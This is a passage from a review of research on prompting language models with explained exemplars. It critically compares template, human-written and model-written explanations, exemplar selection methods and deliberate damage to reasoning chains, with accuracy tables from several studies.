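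| Template, exemplars with the highest misclassification scores | 67.2 | 72.7 |

With random exemplars, the template did no better than the human-written chains. Random exemplars removed 7.9 of the 10.4 points that GPT-3 had gained over plain exemplars, and 10.7 of the 11.9 points that GPT-3.5 had gained.

Oddly, the exemplars with the lowest scores also did much better than random ones. If all three sets had come from the same pool of mistakes, the random exemplars should have performed somewhere between the other two. A likely explanation is that the random exemplars came from all the questions, including ones the large model had answered correctly. In that case, most of the benefit came from showing the model questions it had got wrong, and the proxy's ranking added only 2 or 3 points. The paper's description of the random condition fits either possibility.

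Krishna and colleagues did not test the selected exemplars without explanations, or with human-written ones. Leaving out the explanations would have shown whether giving the model the correct answers to questions it had misjudged was enough. Using human-written explanations would have allowed a fair comparison with the template ones on the same exemplars. Without these tests, it remains possible that key words help only when they accompany a question that is difficult for the model.

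The appendix has some evidence that the key words mattered. With five exemplars, using five key words instead of two raised the average from 60.4% to 64.5% for GPT-3 and from 66.0% to 69.4% for GPT-3.5. The method ranks exemplars without using the key words, so the exemplars should have been the same for both numbers of key words. With ten exemplars, going from five key words to seven made almost no difference. Replacing gradient times input with other ways of scoring words changed the averages by at most 4 points, about a third of the effect of exemplar choice for GPT-3.5.

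Using ten exemplars instead of five also added 2.2 points for GPT-3 and 3.2 for GPT-3.5. Krishna and colleagues do not state how many exemplars the human-written prompts contained, so part of the template's advantage could have come from using more exemplars.

Another reason for doubt is that the key words came from GPT-2. Even after fine-tuning, it got 47.2% on Snarks, where guessing would get about 50%, and 26.9% on Ruin Names, where guessing would get 25%, so it was unlikely to identify the words that reveal the answer. Using an untuned GPT-2 lowered the averages to 62.2% and 65.4%, but this affected both the ranking of exemplars and the choice of key words, so the result doesn't show which caused the drop.

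The exact wording of the template had little effect. Changing the punctuation made no difference, and tailoring the template to Causal Judgment probably helped GPT-3 answer only one more question correctly.

### Changing the exemplars alone

Xu and Zhang (2024) tested exemplar choice separately in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, using a score much like AMPLIFY's but only plain exemplars. They divided the highest probability of any wrong label by the probability of the correct one, which would give 0.81 ÷ 0.19 = 4.3 for the sarcasm example above. They took these probabilities from GPT-3.5, the model they were testing, so they needed no proxy.

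Xu and Zhang started with 16 random exemplars and replaced eight with the questions the model had most confidently misjudged. Average accuracy on five groups of classification tasks rose from 71.2% to 80.0%. This gain of almost 9 points came without any explanations and is about as large as the effect of exemplar choice in AMPLIFY.

But AMPLIFY used only misjudged questions in its prompt. When Xu and Zhang did the same, most of their gain disappeared. Their figures average 72.7%, only 1.5 points better than random exemplars. They attribute this to the mix of labels. If a model tends to misjudge questions with one label, a prompt made up of its mistakes will contain too many questions with that label. The one group of tasks with well-balanced labels lost almost nothing. Their 9-point gain therefore can't be assumed to apply to AMPLIFY, although it does show that exemplar choice can have an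 effect that large.

A Google-led team found a smaller effect in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023). They first chose plain exemplars that resembled the test question and had one of the two labels the model rated most likely. Using only those that the model had misclassified raised the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, by 1.4 points on the medium-sized Flan-PaLM 2. It gave no gain on the large version.

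Human-written explanations also work better when the exemplars are well chosen. In *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a model answer up to 1,000 training questions ten times each and selected those on which its answers varied most. One of the researchers then wrote chains of thought for those questions and, for comparison, for randomly chosen ones.

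| Average over eight datasets, % | Random questions | Most distinct answers | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| Codex | 79.4 | 80.9 | 81.6 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model's answers were spread. All of these scores use a vote over 40 outputs. Choosing uncertain questions raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points, an advantage that the human-written prompts in the AMPLIFY trial did not have. Diao and colleagues also kept the selected questions but replaced their own explanations with the crowd workers' solutions from GSM8K. With Codex, this raised the GSM8K score from 82.2% to 84.0%, about half the effect of choosing uncertain questions instead of random ones.

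The choice of exemplars can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in exemplars without explanations and kept every answer correct. Accuracy often fell substantially, especially with smaller models and harder tasks. Changing the questions alone can therefore raise or lower accuracy, even when the answers are correct.

*No Need for Explanations* (2025) tested a related question, whether models need to be told why an answer is wrong. The researchers showed models incorrect and correct answers side by side, with or without an explanation of the mistake. People then rated 100 explanations that the models wrote after each kind of prompt, without knowing which prompt had been used. The average ratings differed by only 0.03. The raters judged the quality of the explanations, not the accuracy of the answers, but the result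 fits the view that the corrected answer can provide most of the benefit.

### Key words and free text on the same exemplars

In *Self-AMPLIFY*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the trial that included much of what AMPLIFY lacked. They used small open models, so they could measure word importance in the tested model itself. They did this mainly with DeepLift, which compares a word's effect with that of a neutral placeholder. They also gave the model the correct answer and had it write a three-step free-text explanation. For comparison, they ran the original AMPLIFY with BERT, another small model, as the proxy.

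All the prompts with explanations used the same exemplars. The plain prompts apparently did too, since Bhan and colleagues list separate plain scores for exemplars the model had answered correctly and exemplars it had got wrong. The averages below, calculated from their published scores, combine both kinds. Most prompts had eight exemplars with six key words each, but those for the smallest model, Gemma-2B, had four exemplars with four key words each.

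| Accuracy, % | Plain | Key words from BERT | Key words from the model itself | Free text from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all five datasets | 53.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, three larger datasets | 63.5 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, all five | 50.8 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, three larger | 57.2 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| Gemma-7B, all five | 52.9 | 53.8 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
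| Gemma-7B, three larger | 59.5 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-2B, all five | 40.6 | 40.2 | 39.1 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-2B, three larger | 45.3 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 41.7 |

The rows for three datasets leave out Snarks and Causal Judgment, which had fewer than 40 test questions each. (Bhan and colleagues list 39 and 36 questions, but the scores are consistent with 36 and 38, as in AMPLIFY.) The other three datasets, all multiple-choice, had about 300 questions each. Every score in the table comes from a single run.

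The small datasets make the explanations look better than they probably were. With plain exemplars that it had previously got wrong, Mistral answered 13 of the 36 Snarks questions correctly and 12 of the 38 in Causal Judgment. Guessing would do better, since both tasks offer two choices, so something other than a lack of explanations had probably gone wrong with those prompts. On the three larger datasets, adding BERT's key words raised Mistral's score by less than 1 point and Gemma-7B's by almost nothing, although Zephyr's rose by almost 7.

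On average, free text did better than key words for every model. Its lead over the 7-billion-weight models' own key words was between 1.6 and 4.4 points. Both were tested on identical exemplars, so the comparison should have shown an advantage for short key-word templates over reasoning in sentences if there were one. But the models wrote the free text, and Bhan and colleagues did not test human-written explanations, so their trial can't settle how those compare with the template.

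Gemma-2B gained 1 point from free text across all five datasets and nothing from key words. On the larger datasets, it did best with plain exemplars, and key words lowered its score by 7 or 8 points. Bhan and colleagues suggest that a model this small does not reason well enough to use the explanations.

These results also cast doubt on the idea that showing a model questions it got wrong helps by itself. With plain exemplars, the three 7-billion-parameter models averaged 51.6% when shown questions they had got wrong and 53.2% when shown questions they had answered correctly. The AMPLIFY results suggest the opposite for GPT-3, but these models were much smaller, and Bhan and colleagues did not select the most confident mistakes.

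In the most careful part of their study, they repeated each condition ten times on Mistral-7B to test whether the choice of key words mattered. Key words from DeepLift averaged 57.7%, those from KernelShap, which removes words to see how the output changes, averaged 57.5%, and those Mistral named when asked for the important words averaged 57.6%. Random words in the same template averaged 54.6%. Relevant key words therefore added about 3 points, and finding them did not require DeepLift or KernelShap. On Snarks, with exemplars that Mistral had answered correctly, real and random key words all scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

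DeepLift's average over ten runs was also 3.4 points below its average in the single-run table. The repeated runs used fewer questions from the larger datasets, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but a gap that large is a reason to give little weight to differences of a few points in the table.

### Terse and fixed-form exemplars

No published trial appears to have compared human-written and template explanations on the same exemplars with a current model. Dhaini and colleagues discuss AMPLIFY and use several of the same tasks, but their 2026 study compares only human-written and model-written explanations. The closest recent experiments test how short or formulaic exemplar text can be.

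*Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the full chains of thought from Wei and colleagues' 2022 study with prompts that have a model write its reasoning as brief notes, with at most five words per step. Xu, Xie and colleagues wrote the short versions by hand, so both sets are human-written. For a problem about giving away lollipops, the whole short version is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8."

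| Accuracy, % | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, full | GPT-4o, draft | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | Claude, full | Claude, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.3 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 64.6 | 95.8 | 91.4 |
| Dates | 72.6 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 | 89.7 |
| Sports sentences | 90.0 | 95.9 | 98.3 | 90.6 | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| Coin flips | 73.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On GSM8K, drafts kept about 90% of GPT-4o's gain over plain exemplars while cutting its output from 205 tokens to 44. On the sports questions, drafts did slightly better than full chains with both models. These tasks evidently did not require full sentences. Two differences may explain why writing an equation before the answer did not help LaMDA on GSM8K in the 2022 test. LaMDA had to put the whole problem into one equation, whereas a draft can use several, and LaMDA was a far weaker model than GPT-4o or Claude.

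The draft prompts changed both the instruction and the exemplars, so Xu and colleagues reran GSM8K without the exemplars to isolate the instruction's effect. Claude's score with the draft instruction fell from 91.4% to 65.5%, not much better than the 61.9% it got by answering directly. GPT-4o's score fell less, to 84.4%. Removing the exemplars from the full-chain prompts lowered scores much less, by 5.4 points for Claude and 0.6 for GPT-4o. Exemplars therefore still mattered a good deal for eliciting an unusual style of reasoning. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen few such drafts in training, so an instruction alone is not enough for them to produce useful ones.

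Shortening the reasoning lowered scores more for small models. Xu and colleagues tested four models with up to about 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, and drafts scored 8 to 27 points lower than full chains of thought. The drafts still scored much higher than direct answers, which were under 8% correct for all four models.

Later tests of terse reasoning gave similar results, though none of them compares a template with a human-written explanation. *SketchThinker-R1* (2026) tests Chain of Draft on a version of Qwen2.5 that handles both images and text. With Chain of Draft, the model scored 0.5 to 4.2 points lower on four benchmarks than a version trained to reason at ordinary length, but used roughly half as many tokens. *Sketch-of-Thought* (2025) describes three fixed styles of shorthand, including chains of linked concepts, and a small separate model that picks one for each question. It reports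 shorter outputs with the same accuracy or better.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used a program to shorten exemplars written in a fixed form. The task was to turn requests for Python programs into logical formulas. Each exemplar had a labelled request, a numbered list of its requirements, a formula combining them, and notes on how the request differed from the previous one. The program deleted pieces of this text and kept a deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas for two test inputs, and did so again on a second try.

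Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion weights, the program removed an average of 65.3% of the characters without changing the formulas. Llama-3.3-70B needed the least text, and in one run the program removed 87.3% of the exemplar text. The models mostly needed the labels, the requirements and the formulas. They did not need most of the prose or the notes about differences, which were the closest thing in these exemplars to an explanation. The test covered one task and only two inputs, so the shortened exemplars might fail on other inputs. The exemplars also mainly had to convey an output format. On GSM8K, where the model has to find the steps itself, Krishna and colleagues found that a template without steps added about 5 points and a human-written chain about 21.

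## Trials of human-written against model-written explanations

A language model can write explanations much faster and more cheaply than people can, so it matters whether model-written explanations work as well in prompts. In August 2026, Dhaini and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. Explanations by an outside model were about as useful as human-written ones on commonsense questions and somewhat less useful on inference. No explanations, whatever their source, clearly improved on plain exemplars in either task.

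### Where the explanations came from

Dhaini and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B on six sets of 168 to 310 questions. Each prompt had six exemplars, all of them questions that the tested model had got wrong when it answered directly. Each score averages five runs. The explanations had three kinds of author:

- Annotators wrote the human explanations, which come with ECQA and e-SNLI. GSM8K also includes solutions written by people, but the researchers did not use them.
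- GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, served as outside authors. Each received a question with its correct answer and wrote a concise explanation.
- The tested model wrote explanations for its own prompt, in three steps of one sentence each, again with the correct answer in view.

The e-SNLI instructions put the outside authors at a disadvantage by requiring them to write exactly one sentence without hinting at the label, a rule the human annotators did not have. That is probably why neither model gave a reason for "neutral" in the earlier leaf-blowing example.

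### Results with randomly chosen exemplars

The table shows average accuracy over the four tested models. In Boolean Expressions, a task from BIG-Bench Hard, the model must decide whether a formula such as "not True and True" is true or false.

| Accuracy, % | ECQA | e-SNLI | Snarks | Boolean Expressions | Causal Judgment | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no exemplars | 76.0 | 59.3 | 56.6 | 51.6 | 58.7 | 24.6 |
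| Step-by-step instruction alone | 75.6 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 80.6 | 64.8 | 80.9 |
| Plain exemplars | 79.1 | 72.4 | 58.7 | 67.1 | 61.9 | 72.4 |
| Human-written explanations | 77.3 | 72.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9 | 70.1 | 80.1 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| Written by o3-mini | 78.0 | 60.8 | 81.4 | 91.6 | 65.4 | 76.5 |
| Written by the tested model | 75.3 | 71.1 | 55.6 | 87.7 | 65.0 | 69.0 |

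In their abstract, Dhaini and colleagues say that explanations from outside models often help a good deal and "remain competitive with human rationales". Both statements are accurate, but they describe different tasks. The large gains, 21 to 25 points over plain exemplars, came on Snarks and Boolean Expressions, which had no human-written explanations. On the two tasks that did, the outside models were competitive with human explanations that added almost nothing themselves. Human-written explanations scored 1.8 points below plain exemplars on ECQA and 0.2 above them on e-SNLI, while GPT-4o-mini's explanations gained 0.8 points on ECQA and lost 2.3 on e-SNLI.

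On the two tasks tested with both kinds of explanation, human-written and GPT-4o-mini explanations both average 75.0%, and plain exemplars average 75.8%. The study's overall averages, 75.0% for human-written explanations and 77.0% for GPT-4o-mini's, are not directly comparable because the first covers only those two tasks and the second covers six.

The step-by-step instruction, without exemplars, produced much of the gain on Snarks and Boolean Expressions. It scored 16.5 points higher than plain exemplars on Snarks, about three-quarters of the gain from the outside models' explanations, and 13.5 points higher on Boolean Expressions, a little over half of the gain. The outside models' explanations scored 5 or 6 points higher than the instruction on Snarks and 9 to 11 points higher on Boolean Expressions. On GSM8K, the instruction beat explained exemplars from every source.

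Authorship is a poor explanation for why the tested models' own explanations look worse than those of outside models. GPT-4o-mini was both a tested model and an outside author, so it wrote two sets of explanations for its own prompts. On Snarks it scored 51.2% with the set it wrote as a tested model and 80.5% with the set it wrote as an outside author. It knew the correct answer both times, but the explanations were worded differently and the instructions asked for the answer and explanation in a different order. On Boolean Expressions, where GPT-4o-mini scored 97.0% and 96.4% respectively, the order may not have differed in practice. In a Boolean prompt printed in the paper, Llama-3.1-8B followed the exemplars instead of the instruction and explained before it answered.

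A few unstable results also affect the averages. With human-written explanations on ECQA, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 81.2% with a standard deviation of 12 points across its five runs, so at least one run probably scored far lower than the others. With exemplars chosen in other ways, it scored around 86% and varied little. If it had scored 86% here too, the four-model average would have been 78.5%, still slightly below the average with plain exemplars. The low score for o3-mini's explanations on e-SNLI also comes largely from Llama-3.3-70B, which got 43.5% with the random exemplars and between 68% and 77% with other exemplars.

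### Choosing exemplars by faithfulness

Dhaini and colleagues then asked whether some of a model's explanations are more useful than others. They ranked the tested model's own explanations by faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so they used two indirect measures.

The first measure, LExT, averages three checks. In the first, the model writes questions based on its explanation and judges whether the explanation answers them. In the second, it rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and the researchers check whether this changes its choice. In the third, it names five key words, and the researchers remove them and check whether the model reports that it no longer has enough information. The other measure is a single-edit test. The model changes as few words as possible so that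 the explanation supports a different answer, then answers the question again using the edited text. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

LExT and the edit test gave conflicting verdicts on 50.4% of the explanations, about as often as two independent coin tosses would differ, so knowing one verdict barely helped predict the other. This may be partly due to how the researchers turned LExT scores into verdicts. They meant to count the top quarter in each dataset as faithful, but at least 158 of Mistral's 250 explanations for GSM8K passed, which could happen only if many had tied at the cut-off.

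Choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about 1 point over random choice with either measure. Choosing the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 points with LExT and 4.1 with the edit test. But the edit-test drop came entirely from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 69.0% to 30.7%. On the other five tasks, the explanations that the edit test rated least faithful did best, averaging 73.7%, compared with 72.0% for the most faithful and 70.9% for random ones.

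Something in the tested models' own text caused the collapse on GSM8K, not the exemplar questions, since the same questions gave 76.6% with explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote as an outside author. GPT-4o-mini fell to 37.7%, close to the 36.5% it scored when answering directly, so these prompts may have led it to answer before working through the problem.

The faithfulness trials also include a stricter test of human-written explanations. The researchers took the two sets of exemplars with the most faithful explanations and ran them again without the explanations, keeping the questions and answers the same.

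| Accuracy, % | Plain | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, most faithful by LExT | 80.4 | 77.4 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| ECQA, most faithful by edit test | 79.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| e-SNLI, most faithful by LExT | 73.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| e-SNLI, most faithful by edit test | 74.9 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 71.6 |

On ECQA, every kind of explanation lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, human-written explanations gained 2.5 points with one set of exemplars and lost 0.8 with the other. They did better than every kind of model-written explanation on that task. Dhaini and colleagues take this as a sign that human text may suit fine distinctions of meaning, but the ban on hinting at the label could equally explain the outside models' weaker results.

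### Mismatched explanations

If explanations help because of their content, attaching them to the wrong questions should remove the benefit. Dhaini and colleagues kept the questions and answers that LExT had selected and shuffled the explanations within each dataset. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points with GPT-4o-mini's explanations, 6.4 with o3-mini's and 3.8 with the tested model's own. With human-written explanations, accuracy fell by 10.6 points on e-SNLI but did not fall on ECQA, where they had not helped before shuffling.

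They also put explanations from a different dataset into the prompts, using only those written by the outside models. Average accuracy fell by 7.5 points. In one of these prompts, Llama-3.3-70B was given explanations from e-SNLI and then asked what sanctions did to a school's efforts to change. It wrote that a woman checking baggage was probably going to an airport, and got the question wrong.

Even so, irrelevant explanations sometimes led to better answers than no explanations. With explanations of sarcasm attached to Boolean formulas, the models got roughly 82% right, compared with 73.2% for the same exemplars without explanations. The pattern was similar on Snarks with explanations of Boolean formulas. A model can't learn how to evaluate a formula from text about sarcasm, but it can learn that an explanation should come before the answer. On ECQA, e-SNLI and GSM8K, by contrast, accuracy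 was about 10 points lower with explanations from another dataset than with exemplars without explanations.

### ChatGPT as an author in 2023

An earlier trial found a much larger advantage for model-written explanations. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested five now-outdated models on natural language inference and on a paraphrase task, which involves classifying whether two questions mean the same thing.

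Most of their test sets were adversarial, made up of questions chosen or written so that superficial cues, such as shared vocabulary, point to the wrong answer. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" (an invented pair) contain the same words, but neither follows from the other.

Each prompt had eight exemplars, and the researchers ran each test with four different sets. Crowd workers for e-SNLI wrote the human explanations for inference. The researchers wrote their own for paraphrases, some as brief as "completely different questions". ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) explained the same exemplars under two conditions. In one, it received only an instruction and the labelled question. In the other, it also saw one human-written explanation for each possible label (three for inference and two for paraphrases).

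| Average accuracy, % | Plain exemplars | Human-written | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, after human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |

Human-written explanations lowered the average score for three of the five models. Explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing human examples raised it for all five, by 3 to 7 points. The largest gain was on a set of inference questions chosen to contradict common patterns in the training data, where GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose from 51.2% to 75.5% with ChatGPT's explanations and to 59.3% with human-written ones.

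Human-written explanations raised every model's accuracy by up to 6 points on SNLI, the ordinary inference dataset that the exemplars came from. The losses were mostly on adversarial questions and paraphrases.

He and colleagues examined the models' explanations to find the cause. One test pair was "None of them supported her" and "One of them supported her". When prompted with human-written explanations, Zephyr wrote, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her." This repeats the input in the "if … then" form common among crowd workers, without explaining how the two sentences relate. When prompted with ChatGPT's explanations, Zephyr wrote that the second sentence contradicts the first. The researchers measured the longest sequence of words that each explanation shared with the test sentences, and found much more copying when the prompts contained human-written explanations.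 Copying is especially risky on adversarial questions, whose wording is designed to mislead.

Much of the difference between ChatGPT's two sets of explanations came from length. Without human examples, ChatGPT wrote longer explanations, and models prompted with them tended to contradict themselves. To test shorter ones, He and colleagues asked it for brief explanations, again without examples, which averaged 27 tokens. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 56.2% for Mistral, from 58.1% to 62.3% for Zephyr and from 58.8% to 63.4% for Vicuna. All three scores are higher than with human-written explanations. For Vicuna, the individual dataset scores with the explanations ChatGPT wrote after seeing human examples average 65.4%, as in the table above, which is higher than with the short ones. The paper's table of these results instead lists 62.1%, which would make the short ones better.

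Asking for brevity thus recovered between about half and nine-tenths of the gain from human examples. In 2026, Dhaini and colleagues saw no clear link between explanation length and accuracy, although the human-written e-SNLI explanations that did best in their trial were also the shortest, averaging 11 words. They did not vary length independently of other factors.

Explanations written by models other than ChatGPT also did better than those written by crowd workers. Vicuna averaged 60.3% on the inference sets with its own explanations, 62.1% with Llama2's and 63.5% with ChatGPT's, compared with about 56.5% with the crowd workers'. All three models had been shown human-written examples.

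Matching explanations to questions mattered here too. When He and colleagues shuffled ChatGPT's explanations among the exemplars, or replaced them with unrelated human-written ones, GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than it did with no explanations.

### What readers preferred

People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much they helped. Four of the paper's authors rated 100 explanations by ChatGPT and 100 by people, and three of them gave ChatGPT's the higher average. But the explanations ChatGPT wrote without seeing examples produced lower accuracy than human-written ones on four models and about the same on GPT-3.5-turbo. Those it wrote after seeing examples helped more than the human-written ones, and the rated sample included both sets, so the mismatch between ratings and accuracy is weaker than the first set alone suggests.

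Some of the successful model-written explanations were also formulaic. For another test pair, Zephyr imitated ChatGPT's exemplars by writing "The hypothesis is a direct result of the premise" and then naming the label. A program could produce that sentence from the label alone, because it fits any pair in which one statement follows from the other. Seven readers judged 280 explanations that GPT-3.5-turbo gave for correct answers and were satisfied with 86% of them. A common complaint about the rest was that they only restated the input, which He and colleagues labelled "template".

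This makes the contrast with template methods such as AMPLIFY less clear. Fixed wording seems to have helped here when it named the relation between the sentences, which a template that only lists keywords does not do. The trial by He and colleagues did not include a fixed template, so nobody knows whether one sentence per label would have worked as well as ChatGPT's text.

### An explanation for every possible label

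*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, June 2025) extended the method to five newer models. Each exemplar contains an explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones. An inference exemplar contains an argument that the second sentence follows from the first, then one that the two are unrelated, then one that they conflict, and finally the correct label. The prompt includes an instruction to do the same for the new question and pick the label with the most valid reasoning.

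GPT-4o wrote all the explanations after seeing the same few human-written ones that He and colleagues had used. The averages below come from the published scores. Most of the exemplars come from SNLI and from QQP, the ordinary paraphrase set. The adversarial column combines eight test sets.

| Average accuracy, % | SNLI and QQP: plain | One explanation | Every label | Adversarial: plain | One explanation | Every label |
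|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 86.4 | 84.6 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 86.4 | 84.0 | 81.7 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 84.1 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 |
| Phi-4-14B | 83.3 | 85.3 | 75.6 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 66.9 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 |

On adversarial questions, adding one model-written explanation per exemplar raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points for four models but did not help Gemini-1.5-Pro. Explaining every label added another 0.6 to 3.9 points. On the ordinary test sets, explaining every label lowered accuracy for four of the five models compared with plain exemplars, by almost 8 points for Phi-4. Honda and Oka suggest that copying patterns from the exemplars works well when test questions resemble the exemplars, and that the added explanations disturb those patterns.

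They also tested GPT-4o on ANLI, the hardest of the adversarial sets, using plain exemplars followed by "Let's think step by step". It averaged 68.8% across the three parts of the test, compared with 68.2% for exemplars with one explanation each and 64.4% for plain exemplars with no instruction. The ordinary explanations had contributed nothing beyond getting GPT-4o to reason. If the same was true of the 2023 models, part of the advantage of ChatGPT's explanations over the crowd workers' came from prompting better reasoning in the output, which an instruction might also have done. He and colleagues did not test such an instruction, so their results can't show whether this was the case.

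Exemplars that explained every label reached 70.9%. When Honda and Oka instead told GPT-4o to consider why each label might be correct, without showing it how, it often produced ordinary step-by-step reasoning and scored 68.5%. The extra 2 points are expensive, however, since in a separate cost measurement on SNLI, a question with every label explained cost nearly five times as much as one with plain exemplars.

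Honda and Oka show that model-written explanations can still help newer models on difficult questions. They did not test a prompt in which people had written all the explanations, so their results don't update the comparison with human-written ones.

### Arithmetic and medicine

The trials above compare human-written and model-written explanations on classification tasks, where a crowd worker's one-sentence explanation may leave out most of the reasoning. Two studies of older models compared model-written explanations with careful, hand-written chains of thought.

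Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced Auto-CoT in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. A program groups similar questions and picks a typical one from each group, and the model writes a chain of thought for each in response to "Let's think step by step". With these exemplars, text-davinci-002 scored 47.9% on GSM8K and 92.0% on MultiArith, compared with 46.9% and 91.7% with the chains Wei and colleagues wrote by hand. The two sets of exemplars also used different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the chains. It does show that people did not have to write them to get the benefit on mathematics.

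*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Medprompt prompting method, compared expert-written chains of thought with chains that GPT-4 wrote itself. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the experts' chains, which had been written for an earlier medical system, and 86.9% with its own. Both prompts had five fixed exemplars. GPT-4's chains were longer and more detailed, so the 3-point gain may reflect detail as much as authorship. The extra length evidently did not hurt GPT-4, though it had hurt the smaller models that He and colleagues tested.

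Auto-CoT does not use correct answers, so some of its exemplars contain mistakes, while Medprompt discards any chain that ends in the wrong answer. Dhaini and colleagues tested whether knowing the correct answer helps by comparing explanations that a model wrote for its own wrong answer with ones it rewrote after learning the right one. With random exemplars, the rewritten explanations raised average accuracy by 4.7 points over five tasks. Almost all of that gain came from Boolean Expressions, where accuracy rose by 17.7 points, and e-SNLI, where it rose by 6.7. Accuracy on ECQA fell by 3.5 points.

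*AnnoLLM* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2023), by a separate team, found a similar effect when ChatGPT explained the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt. The task was to judge whether an advertising keyword was relevant to a search query. GPT-3.5 scored 67.8% with eight examples without explanations and 75.6% with four that ChatGPT had explained. When ChatGPT wrote its explanations without seeing the correct label, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 3 points, and all five explanations ChatGPT wrote for one of the four examples were wrong.

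The same study included WiC, the word-sense task on which human-written explanations had lowered accuracy for PaLM and Codex in 2022. ChatGPT's explanations raised GPT-3.5's score on WiC from 66.4% to 69.2%, with eight exemplars in both prompts. GPT-3.5 is a different model from those two, but Wang and colleagues had also seen accuracy on WiC recover with model-written explanations and a vote. The harm on WiC seems to have come from the particular human-written explanations used.

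## Trials that damage the explanation on purpose

To find out which properties of an explanation matter, some researchers have taken one set of explained exemplars, damaged a single property in all of them and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. Comparing explanations by two authors can't isolate a property this way, because they differ in length, style, detail and correctness all at once. In the best-known of these trials, explanations with senseless steps still gave most of the benefit of correct ones, but explanations about the wrong subject gave none.

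### The chocolates problem, damaged in seven ways

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that each require combining several facts. (This is Boshi Wang of Ohio State University, not the Wang who led the voting experiments at Google.) The team chose these tests because explained exemplars had already brought large gains on both. For GSM8K, they lightly edited the eight exemplars by Wei and colleagues.

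They divided each chain of thought into bridging objects and language templates. Bridging objects are the intermediate items the model needs to reach the answer, such as numbers and equations in arithmetic, or people, places and things in factual questions. Language templates are the wording around them. Each exemplar has its own language template, which is what remains of a human-written explanation once the numbers or names are removed, so these are different from AMPLIFY's template explanations.

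One exemplar asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The valid explanation adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts by calculating that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah. It then adds the 35 eaten chocolates to get 45 and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The researchers rewrote every exemplar in this way.

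They also damaged two other properties, starting each time from the valid explanations:

- An explanation has relevance if it uses the numbers or names in its question, and if its wording is about the same things and works towards what the question asks. To destroy relevance, the researchers put in random numbers, took the wording from another problem, or did both.
- An explanation has coherence if its steps are in a workable order, so that none depends on a later one. To destroy coherence, they shuffled the numbers, the wording, or both.

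The table shows how the chocolates exemplar and the scores changed. Bamboogle scores give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Explanations in the exemplars | Chocolates exemplar | GSM8K, % | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain exemplars) | 39 | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid steps | 42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45, 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5 | 39.4 |
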